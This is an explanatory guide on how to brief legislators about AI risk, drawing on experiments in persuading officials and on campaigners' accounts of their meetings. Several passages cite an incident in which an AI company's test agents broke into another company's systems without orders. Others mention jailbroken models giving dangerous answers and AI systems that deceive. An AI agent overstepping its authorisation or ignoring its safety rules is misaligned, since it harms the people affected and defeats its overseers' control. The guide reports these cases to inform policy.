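A briefer can usually find out beforehand what a member has heard. Members' posts, press releases and letters to companies often mention the story that prompted them. A staffer can say what constituents have been writing about, and will usually answer a question such as "What did the member see that made you call?" The next step is to read the original source, because details tend to change as a story passes between outlets.

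Coxon's post, for example, referred to "the end of the decade", which was about four years away, but Solender's article opened with a warning about "the next decade", which most readers would take to mean ten years. The article also noted that Coxon had left Anthropic after four months, while The Straits Times reported that he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Both can be true, but a legislator who saw only Solender's article might dismiss him as a newcomer.

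Beginning with what is true in the story helps, especially if the member has already repeated it in public. Cruz had told a television audience about Musk's 10–20% estimate. Calling the figure nonsense would mean asking him to admit a mistake, but a briefer could instead say, "That is Musk's own estimate, and other experts give very different ones," which he could add next time.

| What the member has heard | What is true | What to add |
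|---|---|---|
| Insiders say AI will kill everyone within a few years | Coxon and at least two Anthropic employees said publicly that it could | "Could" is not "will", and Hubinger's own estimate was more than 10% over ten years |
| An AI escaped and attacked a company | OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face without orders | OpenAI had told them to attack a test program and had turned off some safeguards |
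| Regulating AI means losing to China | Rules that delay American models could reduce the country's lead | A long pause would cause far more delay than a duty to report incidents |
| Coxon's warning was a political stunt | Some groups that share his concern have ties to Anthropic staff | His motives do not settle whether he is right |

Some briefers avoid corrections for fear that people will cling harder to the mistake. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2019) tested for this with more than 10,100 participants and 52 political claims, and hardly ever found it. People generally moved towards the correct fact, even when it was awkward for their own side. However, the participants were members of the public who had nothing to lose by changing their minds. A legislator who has given a speech on the subject does have something to lose, so it is better to correct them in private.

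A correction may not change the member's position. In the German experiments, news changed what readers believed about the facts without changing the policies they wanted. A member who learns that OpenAI had turned off some safeguards may still oppose regulation or support a ban, and can have good reasons for either. The correction has worked if the member stops repeating the mistake. The staffer who writes the member's next statement needs the correction in writing.

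## Choosing the message, the format and the speaker

A briefer who knows what a member has heard still has to choose the message, the format and the speaker. Most advice on these choices comes from people who brief legislators for a living, and they rarely get to compare two approaches. Political scientists have compared approaches in experiments on serving officials, by randomly varying what the officials received and recording what they did next. Few of these experiments were about AI.

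### Stories and fact sheets

In the main experiment on AI, run in late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). Each office got one of six versions at random. Two told a story, two offered expert information with a fact sheet, and two gave only some background on the think tank and a link to its website. In each pair, one email presented AI as a matter of economic and international competition and the other as a matter of ethics. The competition story was about the rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial-recognition software.

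The emails also invited legislators to an online seminar. Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if somebody clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the seminar, or attended it. Compared with the plain background, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff regard the two as equally effective. The ethical emails did as well as the competitive ones, regardless of the legislator's party.

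Both percentages are relative, so their importance depends on how many offices responded to the plain background. If 5% did, about 6.4% would have responded to the expert fact sheets and 6.7% to the stories. With some 2,400 offices in each group, that would mean 34 and 41 extra responses, respectively. An increase of that size would be useful to a think tank that emails every statehouse in the country, but a briefer with one committee to reach would hardly notice the difference.

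A click also shows only that somebody in the office, perhaps an intern, opened a link. That person may have misread the page or disagreed with it. Part of the increase may also have come from the links themselves, since a particular story or fact sheet is more tempting to open than an organisation's home page.

The result may not apply to warnings about loss of control, because the ethical story was about a man police arrested by mistake, not about human extinction. The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT came out. Politicians of both parties have since adopted particular narratives about AI, so an email about competition with China might now work better in some offices than in others.

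Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions responded more, as did those in states that had not yet passed a law on AI. Schiff and Schiff point out that the legislatures with the least access to information were also harder to reach by email. A phone call or a visit may be a better use of time there.

Stories also did better in other email experiments. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials on drug policy, each involving between 5,946 and 11,212 emails. All the emails included fact sheets, and some added a personal story. The researchers chose legislators who already championed the subject, so the trials provide little evidence about members who don't care about it.

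A story works well as an opening, but a legislator can't judge from one incident how often such things happen. A briefer can follow the story with a sentence about frequency: "In July, a company's test agents broke into another company without orders. Nobody outside the companies knows how often this happens, because few laws make them report it." Both sentences are true, and the briefer can then turn to a bill on incident reports.

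Polls of constituents can affect how legislators vote. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Butler and Nickerson polled people in New Mexico about a spending proposal and sent a randomly chosen half of the state's House members the results for their own districts. Members who got the results were more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted. A poll on AI is harder to use, because many people have no settled opinion and their answers change with the wording. A briefer who cites such a poll should give the exact question.

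### One page and a short meeting

In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) measured which bills legislators signed after a briefing. The study covered 76 legislators and 16 bills about military veterans in the lower house of an unnamed Southern state. Zelizer randomly picked four bills for each legislator to hear about, so he could compare those with the bills the same legislator had not heard about.

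The briefings were face-to-face meetings with a staffer from the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group of legislators. Zelizer said in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* that he held the meetings himself. All 76 legislators agreed to meet, and 74 attended in person. Another listened by phone while she drove to the Capitol, and the last sent an assistant.

Each legislator received a one-page report on each bill. It named the sponsors and described the current law, the problem, the proposed change and the cost. One report was about students training as military officers, who could lose two semesters of a state scholarship because of their extra courses. The bill would create an exemption for them, at a cost of at least $200,000 a year. Legislators also heard that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

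Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they had heard about, compared with 8.1% of those they had not. That difference of 5.4 percentage points amounts to about one extra cosponsorship for every 19 bills explained, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 points.

The briefings seem to have done more than remind legislators that the bills existed. They added about as many signatures to bills that reached a floor vote, which every member presumably knew about, as to bills that did not. Legislators briefed on a bill with a serious drafting error were 16 points less likely to cosponsor it and 17 points less likely to vote for it, even though the sponsor had corrected the error by then. Zelizer warns against relying on one bill that he singled out afterwards, but the result suggests that legislators listened to what he told them and weren't just being polite.

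*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) reports that the briefings mostly persuaded members who were already inclined to support a bill, which widened the gap between them and everyone else. Zelizer later found that group discussions among legislators seemed to reduce the partisan divide over bills. A briefer who needs votes from both parties may therefore do better with a joint meeting than with a series of private ones.

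Veterans' bills were an easy subject. No lobbyist in the state represented veterans, and only one of the bills that reached a vote had any votes against it. The legislators also worked part-time and had little staff. Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's position on something as familiar and divisive as Obamacare.

### Trials in Congress, Brazil and the development banks

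In *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021) tested a slower method in the US Congress, for policy on children and families. Their programme, the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, finds out what an office is already working on, matches the office with researchers who study that subject, and helps them to meet and stay in touch. The team chose at random which offices received this help.

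*Connecting Legislators and Researchers Leads to Policies Based on Scientific Evidence* (Social Science Space, 2024), written by one of the programme's designers, reports that legislators who had the help introduced 23% more bills that referred to research evidence, and that their staff came to value research more. However, a bill that cites research can still be a bad one, and the people who ran the programme also evaluated it. The programme started with each office's own priorities, which would suit AI well, because a member who works on banking or veterans' health may have more use for a researcher who knows about AI in that field than for a general lecture on risk.

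Hjort, Moreira, Rao and Santini tested in Brazil whether information changes what local governments do (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021). They invited a random selection of mayors to a session about taxpayer reminder letters, which earlier studies had shown to increase payment. Learning about this research made a mayor's municipality 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters. But unlike a law on frontier models, a reminder letter is cheap, a mayor can order one without a vote, and other governments had already measured its effect.

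In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville studied how officials interpret evidence. At workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, they asked participants to estimate the effect of an aid programme, showed them study results, and asked again. Participants changed their estimates more when the results were better than they had expected than when the results were worse, and they took too little account of how uncertain the results were. They were giving estimates, not making decisions, and might have been more careful with a real budget. If legislators have the same habits, they could treat a guess about extinction as if it were as reliable as a measured result, and give too little weight to bad news about a project they already support.

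### Adapting the page to AI

In all these trials, officials received facts that somebody had measured or could look up. The results are encouraging for a briefer who wants to explain what a bill says, what current law requires or what happened in a documented incident, but they are much weaker evidence that a briefing can settle a legislator's view of the chance of catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, weeks of argument hardly changed the forecasts of people who had much more time than a legislator does.

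Zelizer's one-page format is still easy to adapt. The example below is for an invented state bill. It adds rows that were less necessary for his veterans' bills, covering what experts dispute and who wrote the page.

| Heading | What the page could say |
|---|---|
| Bill and sponsors | Companies that develop frontier models would have to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Sponsors: one member of each party |
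| Current law | This state has no such rule. California usually allows 15 days. New York will require reports within 72 hours from 1 January 2027 |
| Problem | In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI took eight days to notice |
| What would change | State officials would learn of similar incidents within days, even if the company would rather keep them private |
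| Cost | The state budget office's estimate for staff to read the reports, and the companies' estimate of their own costs |
| What experts dispute | Whether AI agents will become harder to control faster than companies improve their safeguards |
| Who prepared this page | The author, the author's employer and main funders, and whether they support the bill |

A member could support or oppose this bill without an opinion on extinction risk. If the member asks about extinction risk, the briefer can use the row on what experts dispute to explain the disagreement. The page also contains very few numbers, so a chatbot has fewer to get wrong when a staffer asks it for a summary.

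### Live demonstrations

A demonstration can make an unfamiliar ability easy to grasp. Senator Blumenthal opened a hearing in May 2023 by playing a recording of what sounded like his voice, then revealed that software had cloned it from his speeches and that ChatGPT had written the words. This worked well because anyone in the room could hear proof of exactly what he claimed, that a computer could imitate a senator.

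Demonstrations of dangerous abilities usually prove less than they appear to. In April 2026, members of the House Homeland Security Committee saw "jailbroken" models, meaning models altered or tricked so that they ignore their safety rules. According to Anews, a Turkish news site relaying a report by Axios, the demonstrations showed how such tools could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called what he saw "very scary" and said AI needed guardrails.

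Pfluger learned that a jailbroken model will answer such questions, but he could not have learned from that alone whether the answers were correct or went beyond what a search engine would find, or how many people had tried to use them. A similar argument broke out at the first AI Insight Forum in 2023. The Washington Post reported that Tristan Harris, who runs a group critical of technology companies, told senators his team had spent $800 and a few hours removing the safeguards from one of Meta's models, which then explained how to make a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, replied that anyone could find the same information online.

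Neither statement settles the matter. A senator would need to know how much better an untrained person does with the model than with a search engine. Researchers can test this by giving the same task to two groups, one using each. A briefer who plans a demonstration should find out whether anyone has run this test, and report the result right after the demonstration. If nobody has, the briefer can say so.

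Some other details help a member to interpret what they see:

- how many attempts the team made before one worked
- whether the public can get the model, or only its developer
- whether a specialist checked that the dangerous answer was correct
- what the same model did when its safeguards were working

A demonstration can also be falsely reassuring, since one refusal or failure in front of a committee doesn't prove that a model is harmless. Letting members choose some of the tasks would make it harder for the presenter to show only successes or only failures. No experiment seems to have tested what legislators remember from a demonstration a month later. The main risk is that they will remember being frightened but forget why, so the written page matters as much after a demonstration as after an ordinary meeting.

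### The same briefing from different people

Scientists are often told to leave persuasion to lobbyists, who know the members. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) tested whether the speaker matters. The experiment took place in the same Southern legislature as Zelizer's first, a year later, again with 16 veterans' bills. Some of the 81 legislators were due to hear from a caucus staffer, some from a citizen advocate, and the rest from neither. The advocate was a disabled veteran who had interned in the legislature and interviewed its members on his own local television show. He gave the same information as the staffer.

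Legislators cosponsored 26.7% of the bills assigned to the staffer, 13.5% of those assigned to the advocate and 16.3% of the others. The staffer's figure was inflated because, by chance, he had been assigned more than his share of two popular bills. After Camp and colleagues adjusted for that, his briefings raised support by 4 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way, and the advocate's lowered it by about 1 point. Both changes could be due to chance. The results fit the idea that legislators trust neutral staff more than advocates, but they are weaker evidence for it than the paper's abstract suggests.

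In three further experiments in a Northern state, lobbyists for colleges emailed research on education funding to about 200 legislators and asked them to support it on Twitter. The research made no detectable difference. But hardly anyone tweeted in any group, and an email asking for a tweet is a poor substitute for a conversation. Camp and colleagues also cite a study in which lobbyists who took legislators' staff to dinner changed the legislators' positions, while those who met staff in the capitol building did not.

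Some speakers also get meetings much more easily than others. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet local members who had donated to campaigns. The group told a random selection of the offices that these people were donors. Senior officials were three to four times more likely to attend when their office had been told. Who gets a meeting is therefore a poor guide to who has the best information, and a staffer who wants a balanced view of AI may have to invite people who would not get a meeting by asking.

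### What each speaker knows and stands to gain

Every speaker on AI has some interest in the outcome, including those who are unpaid. A staffer can still include any of them, but needs to know what each speaker's interest is.

| Speaker | What they know best | What they may gain | What they should disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Unreleased models, internal tests, how customers use its products | Sales, lighter rules, or rules that hurt its rivals | Related products, bills it supports or opposes, political spending |
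| Campaign group | The arguments, the bill and who supports it | Progress for its cause, members, donations | Main funders, the law it wants |
| Independent scientist | Published research and its weaknesses | Grants, consulting work, attention for a theory | Funders, payments from companies, any deal for access to models |
| Former employee | How the company worked until they left | A rise in the value of shares, a new job, a book | Shares, leaving date, any agreement that limits what they can say |
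| Fellow placed in an office | Technical training, plus the office's daily work | Experience, a career in policy | Who pays the salary, recent employers |
| Another legislator | Colleagues' objections, workable wording, what lobbyists said | Support for a bill, or votes at the next election | Relevant donations, who briefed them |

#### AI companies

Companies often hold evidence that nobody else has. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee about models that are good at finding weaknesses in software. In a classified briefing, a company can describe weaknesses that criminals could exploit if they knew of them. But its critics can't attend and usually can't find out what it said, so they are less likely to catch a mistake.

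According to Anews, the discussions also touched on a White House memo that accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale. Both companies would benefit from action against such copying. They also sell, or plan to sell, the kind of model they were warning about, and calling a model too powerful to release makes it sound impressive to customers. The danger may still be real. The staff could ask for an unclassified summary and invite a government tester from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to say which claims the center has checked.

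The Hugging Face break-in showed that even an honest company may not know what its own systems are doing. So asking it "How would you know if this had happened?" may reveal more than asking whether it has.

#### Campaign groups

A campaign group usually states its aim openly, which makes it easier for policymakers to allow for that aim. Staff at a group such as ControlAI know the case for regulation well, but they probably won't present the case against it as enthusiastically. A briefer from such a group can gain some trust by naming the group's best-informed opponent and suggesting that the policymaker also speak to that person.

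Groups that oppose regulation have causes and funders too. Some call themselves research institutes, so their names don't reliably show what they advocate or who funds them. A staffer can ask any organisation who its five largest donors are and whether any of them makes AI or invests in it.

#### Independent scientists

Many legislators would like to hear more from academics. *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, an interview study on health policy, quotes one participant who said it "would be great if academics contacted us more" so that fewer ideas came from lobbyists. The participants all agreed that expanding independent research agencies would help most. Jacobson and colleagues also found that deference to nonpartisan experts made early compromises on state AI bills easier.

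The usual advice to scientists is to inform legislators without recommending a policy. The co-founder of the Research-to-Policy Collaboration wrote in Undark (2024) that researchers' information is most credible when they do not advocate a political agenda. To test a similar claim, Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed Americans different statements from a fictional climate scientist. The scientist's credibility suffered when he called for more nuclear power plants, but not when he made other recommendations, such as limiting carbon emissions. The participants were members of the public, and legislators may be quicker to suspect a motive. A scientist who does recommend a policy can at least distinguish the research findings from their own opinion.

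A scientist can be independent of AI companies in some ways but not others. Many academics have worked for one, and those who test unreleased models need the developer's permission. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research set a good example after the Hugging Face break-in by publishing the terms on which OpenAI had given them access.

#### Former employees

Former employees can describe things a company would prefer to keep quiet, but some have signed agreements not to. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing staff to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the requirement after the report. A staffer should still ask former employees of any AI company whether an agreement limits what they can say.

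Someone who has worked at a company is a good witness to what it did, but that experience does much less to prove a forecast. When Jacob Coxon described what colleagues at Anthropic believed, he was reporting something he had been able to observe. His statement to New York's council about losing control of AI was a prediction, and people with similar experience disagree with it. A committee could take the two kinds of testimony in separate parts of a hearing and ask for documents to support the account of events.

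Giving up shares, as Coxon did, removes one reason to doubt a witness's motives, but a witness can be right or wrong whether or not they own shares.

#### Other legislators

Policymakers are often more receptive to a colleague than to an outsider. Rutgers' *Role of State Legislators with STEM Backgrounds in Advancing Evidence-Informed AI Legislation* (2024) cites earlier research in which legislators with scientific training were trusted sources for their colleagues, and proposes sending such legislators regular briefings on AI. The project was still only a plan when its leaders described it.

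Zelizer has stronger evidence that information spreads between members. In the Southern legislature, most members shared a suite of offices, usually with a friend. Because he had chosen at random whom to brief, he could check whether briefing one member affected others in the same suite. He concluded that this influence was larger than earlier studies had suggested. Two previous experiments had found little or no influence, but one of them studied members who happened to have neighbouring offices rather than friends. A briefer with time for only one meeting might therefore choose the member whom others on the committee ask for advice.

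Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* describes "Frontier AI Legislators", a private chat where nine state legislators from seven states can compare what lobbyists have told them and share draft wording. Alex Bores, a New York assembly member, started it after he and others realised that lobbyists were "going state by state, and sometimes saying different things to different people". While working on New York's RAISE Act, Bores and his co-sponsor dropped a section on outside audits that they thought had become too weak. They did so partly because members in other states feared that lobbyists would treat it as the most any state should require.

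The group had no Republican members when Axios wrote about it, and at least two of its members were running for Congress. It can help like-minded legislators check facts, but a Republican who hears that a bill came from a Democratic group chat may trust it less. Senator Sanders's private briefing had a similar weakness, since he chose all the speakers. For a divided committee, a sponsor from each party could invite one speaker, and the two sponsors could agree on a third.

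### The dispute over privately funded fellows

Fellows work in a legislator's office for a year or so while an outside organisation pays them. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in Congress this way since 1973. An office that cannot afford an AI specialist may get one for free, and the fellow will attend internal meetings closed to lobbyists.

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was funding AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz provided most of Open Philanthropy's money, and the foundation had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics objected that the fellows could steer Congress's attention away from present harms such as bias and towards distant catastrophes. They also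 feared that Congress might adopt licensing rules that only the largest companies could afford to follow.

Horizon replied that it does not take positions on policy or tell fellows what to work on, and that its funders do not choose the fellows. Its defenders pointed out that Congress badly needs technical staff and that outside funders had paid for fellows for decades. In December 2023, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund AAAS fellows who worked on AI in Senate offices. AAAS defended its programme as independent of its donors. The two reports suggest that the problem extends beyond one set of beliefs about AI, since both the companies and people worried about extinction had paid for staff whom Congress itself would not fund.

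Nobody has shown that either group of fellows changed a bill in their funders' favour. It would be hard to find out, because fellows influence policy largely through private advice. A funder could influence policy without giving any instructions, by paying for people who already take a certain risk seriously. But an office that turned away every such fellow might end up relying on lobbyists, who have a more direct interest in the result.

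House rules already forbid offices to give fellows work that would benefit their sponsors, apart from what the fellows learn. The rule is easy to apply when the sponsor is a company that wants a contract, but harder when it is a foundation with an interest in a whole field of policy. An office can reduce the risk by naming the fellow's funder at the top of any memo on AI, having a permanent employee read the memo before the member does, and asking someone who disagrees with the funder to comment on it. Congress could end most of the dispute by paying for the posts itself. Twenty specialists at $150,000 each, including benefits, would cost $3 million a year.

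## Holding the meeting and judging what it achieved

An office with its own AI fellow can ask questions all year. Other offices get a meeting of 30 to 45 minutes, and most advice on how to use it comes from people who have held dozens of these meetings. Their accounts are practical and detailed, but none of them had a comparison group, and nearly all of them wanted the legislator to support something.

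García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* covers ControlAI's work up to February 2026. She counts 140 first meetings, 126 with British parliamentarians and 14 with staffers alone. The American accounts mostly concern staffers. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, describes the 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus (Akash Wasil, then at the Center for AI Safety) held in May and June 2023. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a campaign group in Washington, reported 406 congressional meetings in less than two years. He was writing in 2025 to ask for donations to keep the group open, so he had a reason to dwell on its successes.

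### Before the meeting

Getting a meeting is easier than many briefers expect. Wasil sent a short email to technology staffers, and García Martínez wrote to parliamentarians she had never met. She kept writing to those who did not answer, and some thanked her for it. But a first meeting proves little. Green-Lowe notes that even unwelcome groups can usually see a junior staffer once or twice, because offices find it easier to humour them than to refuse.

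The briefer then needs to find out what the member has said about AI and what the member could do about it. In Britain, anyone can search Hansard, the official record of debates, by keyword. García Martínez found that members' reactions depended less on their party than on whether they had a background in computing or an earlier interest in problems that need cooperation, such as climate change. She had expected Conservative and Labour members to react differently.

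In Congress, a member's committee largely determines which laws the member can change. In *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate*, Serena Booth draws on her time with the Democratic staff of the Banking Committee and calls it a misconception that AI is unregulated. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 never mentions AI, but it requires a bank that refuses a loan to explain why. Booth argues that this effectively rules out using large neural networks to help make the decision. She also notes that five of the seven federal financial regulators can examine the technology companies that supply banks, but the agency that oversees mortgage finance cannot. A member of the Banking Committee could propose a short bill to give it that power.

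Wasil brought too much to read. He and his colleagues had written a paper of more than 20 pages, and he didn't start carrying a printed one-page summary until halfway through his trip. Wagstaff (2026), in *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, also recommends a single page, ideally delivered in person. Torres, in *Congressional Briefing Printouts*, offers a four-page briefing to leave with the office and a one-page card for the speaker. Separating them makes sense because the briefing has to be in whole sentences for its readers, while the speaker needs prompts.

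### The first five minutes

Wasil usually began by asking whether the staffer had questions or would rather hear about his work. Most staffers wanted him to start, but asking takes a few seconds and occasionally keeps the briefer from addressing the wrong question.

García Martínez opens with the 2023 statement on extinction and hands over the list of people who signed it. One parliamentarian noticed that Bill Gates had signed. When a campaigner says that AI could wipe out humanity, the listener asks why anyone should believe it, but a parliamentarian who has just read the list is more likely to ask what worried the signatories.

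This works well for a campaign because the member hears who is worried before hearing why. A neutral briefer could use the same list but would have to add that other prominent researchers, including LeCun, did not sign.

Briefers also disagree about small talk. At one meeting that had started late, an MP offered to fetch coffee. García Martínez declined because she wanted to save time, but her colleague accepted, and the MP spent five minutes in the queue. The colleague explained that people who rush through their talking points look as if they will disappear once they have made the sale. But a former congressional fellow interviewed for AERA's *Q&A* found that the most effective presentations on Capitol Hill "got to their requests quickly". Five minutes is a ninth of a 45-minute briefing at Westminster and a sixth of a 30-minute one in Washington, so the right amount of small talk may depend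 on where the meeting is held.

### Explaining from further back

Most explanations assume more knowledge than policymakers have. García Martínez begins with how developers train an AI system, moves on to agents, and only then gives examples of systems that deceive people. British parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs a model to deceive. She also quotes an American advocate who met a member of Congress unaware that people cannot simply read how a language model reaches its answers. The director of another member's district office asked the advocate for help explaining what a data centre is.

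Listeners who miss a step in an explanation tend to fill it in themselves. Some assume, for example, that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to deceive anyone. A briefer can point out that a chess program sets traps without disliking its opponent.

García Martínez warns against using the terms "AGI", "machine learning", "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking". Some are easy to replace. For example, "jailbreaking" can become "getting a model to ignore its safety rules". "Loss of control" needs more explanation. The House of Lords Library distinguishes an active form, in which an AI system itself undermines human control, from a passive one, in which people stop checking what it does. The passive form might happen because the system's decisions are too fast or complex to follow, or because people trust automated answers too much. It is a good place to start because policymakers may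 already have seen a small example, such as someone forwarding a chatbot's summary of a bill without reading the bill.

### Common objections

Members and staffers raise similar objections in London and Washington. The table gives the campaigners' usual replies and what a neutral briefer could add.

| Objection or question | A campaigner's reply | What a neutral briefer could add |
|---|---|---|
| "It's only good for recipes" | Real examples of what AI systems have done (García Martínez) | Which model did you use, and when? Here is one recent success and one recent failure |
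| "The board would stop it" | Do boards always prevent harm? (García Martínez) | Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, but OpenAI took eight days to notice what its own agents had done |
| "The companies are hyping their products" | Independent scientists are worried too, and some employees gave up shares to speak out (García Martínez) | Other independent scientists disagree, and sincere people can be wrong |
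| "We can't even get suicide videos off the internet" | That is why the law should act before release (García Martínez) | An early law can also fail. Who would enforce this one? |
| "We would lose to China" | Full testing might add three weeks, and better security would make American models harder to copy (Green-Lowe) | That estimate comes from a supporter. The companies may expect a longer delay |
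| "What does group X think?" | An accurate list of supporters and opponents (Green-Lowe) | Each opponent's best reason, and someone to call |

The objection about boards depends on the rarely stated causal claim that directors will learn of a danger in time and act on it. García Martínez sensibly advises asking questions until a belief like this comes out. But her example, whether boards "always function perfectly", is a leading question because nobody could say yes. Asking it wins the exchange without showing how often boards fail. A better question is "What would the board need to know, and who would tell it?"

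García Martínez distinguishes confidence from competence, and recommends that a briefer tell the member when a question is outside the briefer's expertise. The briefer can write the question down and answer it later.

### The request and the follow-up

A parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through one explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now mentions possible next steps much earlier. In Washington, many staffers asked Wasil for draft legislation, and he wished he had brought some.

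A neutral adviser cannot ask for support but can set out the member's choices. The member could question a witness, request a study from the Government Accountability Office, propose an amendment, or wait for a particular piece of evidence. The adviser can say what each choice would achieve and how much work it would take.

Campaigners also need to decide what they would give up. García Martínez gives the example of carbon pricing, where someone who could accept either a tax or a trading system has more room to build support. The Center for AI Policy made such a concession in April 2025, when it rewrote its model bill to rely more on private auditors and less on officials, in the hope of attracting Republicans.

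After the meeting, Wasil sent everyone his finished paper and wrote personally to those who had shown strong interest. García Martínez asks whether a colleague might also want a briefing. The Center for AI Policy met with most of the staffers responsible for AI about once a quarter, or only two hours a year with each. Constituents can keep in touch too. *You should start a local org to lobby your representatives* is by a volunteer who spends two to six hours a week on the work and has a continuing relationship with one House member's staff.

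### One in three, and blank stares

In May 2025 García Martínez reported that one in three of the lawmakers she had met had publicly backed ControlAI's statement, which mentions extinction, although staffers and MPs had told her beforehand that nobody would sign it. By contrast, when Green-Lowe's group talked to congressional staffers about a ban or pause on superintelligence, the usual result was "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". Proposals for compulsory audits led to more invitations.

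They asked for different things, which probably explains much of this. ControlAI's statement calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which is closer to an audit than to a pause. It also says that the government had already promised such regulation, so a Labour MP could sign without opposing the party. ControlAI began to press for a ban on superintelligence only later, when it had many supporters.

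Wasil's meetings also suggest that the word "extinction" was not the problem. He met the same kind of staffers as Green-Lowe did, in the same city, and had expected some of them to laugh, but most had no strong views and several were already worried. However, he was proposing a licensing system, not a halt.

The result may also depend on the audience. A parliamentarian can agree to sign during the meeting, whereas a staffer has to avoid committing the member to anything embarrassing. About 35% of García Martínez's briefings were with members of the House of Lords, who never face an election. The country could also affect the result, because most leading AI companies are American and Congress would be stopping its own industry.

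Green-Lowe wrote before the Hugging Face break-in and Senator Sanders's bill, and attitudes may also have changed since then. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* is a volunteer's account of asking congressional staffers to support a treaty with China to halt frontier AI. The staffers asked useful questions and showed some interest, but the volunteer found the meetings hard to evaluate.

The accounts alone are not enough to separate these explanations, because the two groups differed in request, audience, country and, partly, date. One organisation could separate them by randomly assigning congressional offices to hear a proposal for either a pause or audits, holding all the meetings in the same month, and counting how many offices in each group agree to a second meeting. For now, someone who proposes a pause in Washington should expect a harder meeting than someone who proposes audits, but neither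 has good reason to avoid mentioning extinction.

### Informing and persuading

A briefer has informed a member if the member can accurately say what is known and what experts dispute, whatever the member then decides. Persuading means getting the member to adopt the briefer's conclusion. ControlAI counts signatures, which measure persuasion.

The signatures are also hard to interpret because the statement combines different kinds of claim. It begins with a fact that a sceptic could accept, that prominent people have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Next comes a forecast that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The last sentence makes a causal assumption, that binding regulation would let Britain keep the benefits of AI while reducing the risks. An MP who signs may strongly believe all of this or may mainly want the government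 to keep its promise.

Campaign material usually leaves out the other side. Torres's four-page briefing includes the extinction statement, quotations from chief executives, polls, incidents and a policy proposal, but experts who disagree do not appear in the list of contents. Campaigners can reply that legislators hear the other side from industry. lgonza, who helped to write a 2026 evaluation of ControlAI for the Effective Altruism Forum, counts 314 AI-related meetings between the industry and ministers at Britain's technology department over about fifteen months, almost nine for every meeting with anyone else. But ControlAI mostly briefs backbenchers, not ministers. García Martínez says technology firms often lobby backbenchers too, although nobody publishes a count.

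A campaign's best argument can also be incomplete. García Martínez points out that engineers must show that a bridge is safe before it opens, and asks why AI should be different. A neutral briefer would explain that engineers can calculate the load on a bridge, but there is no agreed way to prove that a frontier model is safe. Members should know before they vote that a law demanding such proof could amount to a ban, even if some of them would welcome one.

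### A thirty-minute meeting on one question

Suppose a senator on the Commerce Committee must decide whether companies should have to pass an outside audit before releasing a frontier model. A neutral briefer has half an hour with the senator's staffer.

| Minutes | What the briefer does |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | Says who pays for the briefing, then asks what the staffer has heard and when the senator has to decide |
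| 3–5 | States the question and hands over the page |
| 5–10 | Explains what an AI agent is and what happened at Hugging Face |
| 10–17 | Gives the best case for audits and the best case against, with about the same time for each |
| 17–25 | Answers questions, and writes down any that need checking |
| 25–28 | Goes through the senator's options |
| 28–30 | Asks how the staffer would explain the dispute to the senator, and agrees when to follow up |

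The question at the end is worth the time because the senator will hear the staffer's version of the briefing. The briefer can use the answer to correct any misunderstanding before the staffer passes it on.

The page could look like this:

Should companies have to pass an outside audit before they release a frontier model? (December 2026)

| Point | Status | Why | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
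| No federal law requires an outside audit of a frontier model | Known | Congress has passed no law on frontier models | Whether a new law is needed |
| Some companies let outsiders test their models, on terms the companies set | Known | Outside testers need the developer's permission | Whether the law should guarantee access |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, not after a release | Known | OpenAI and outside investigators published accounts | Whether audits should start before a company tests or uses a model internally |
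| Auditors would find dangers that companies miss | Disputed | Tests can fail to reveal an ability, and outsiders see only part of the evidence | Whether to require audits now or pay for better tests first |
| Audits would help Chinese companies catch up | Disputed | Nobody knows how long a thorough audit would take, or how much a short delay matters | Whether to set a time limit |
| Auditors paid by the company would be independent | Disputed | Companies also pay their financial auditors, who catch many errors but have missed some large frauds | Who chooses the auditor, and whether officials check the work |

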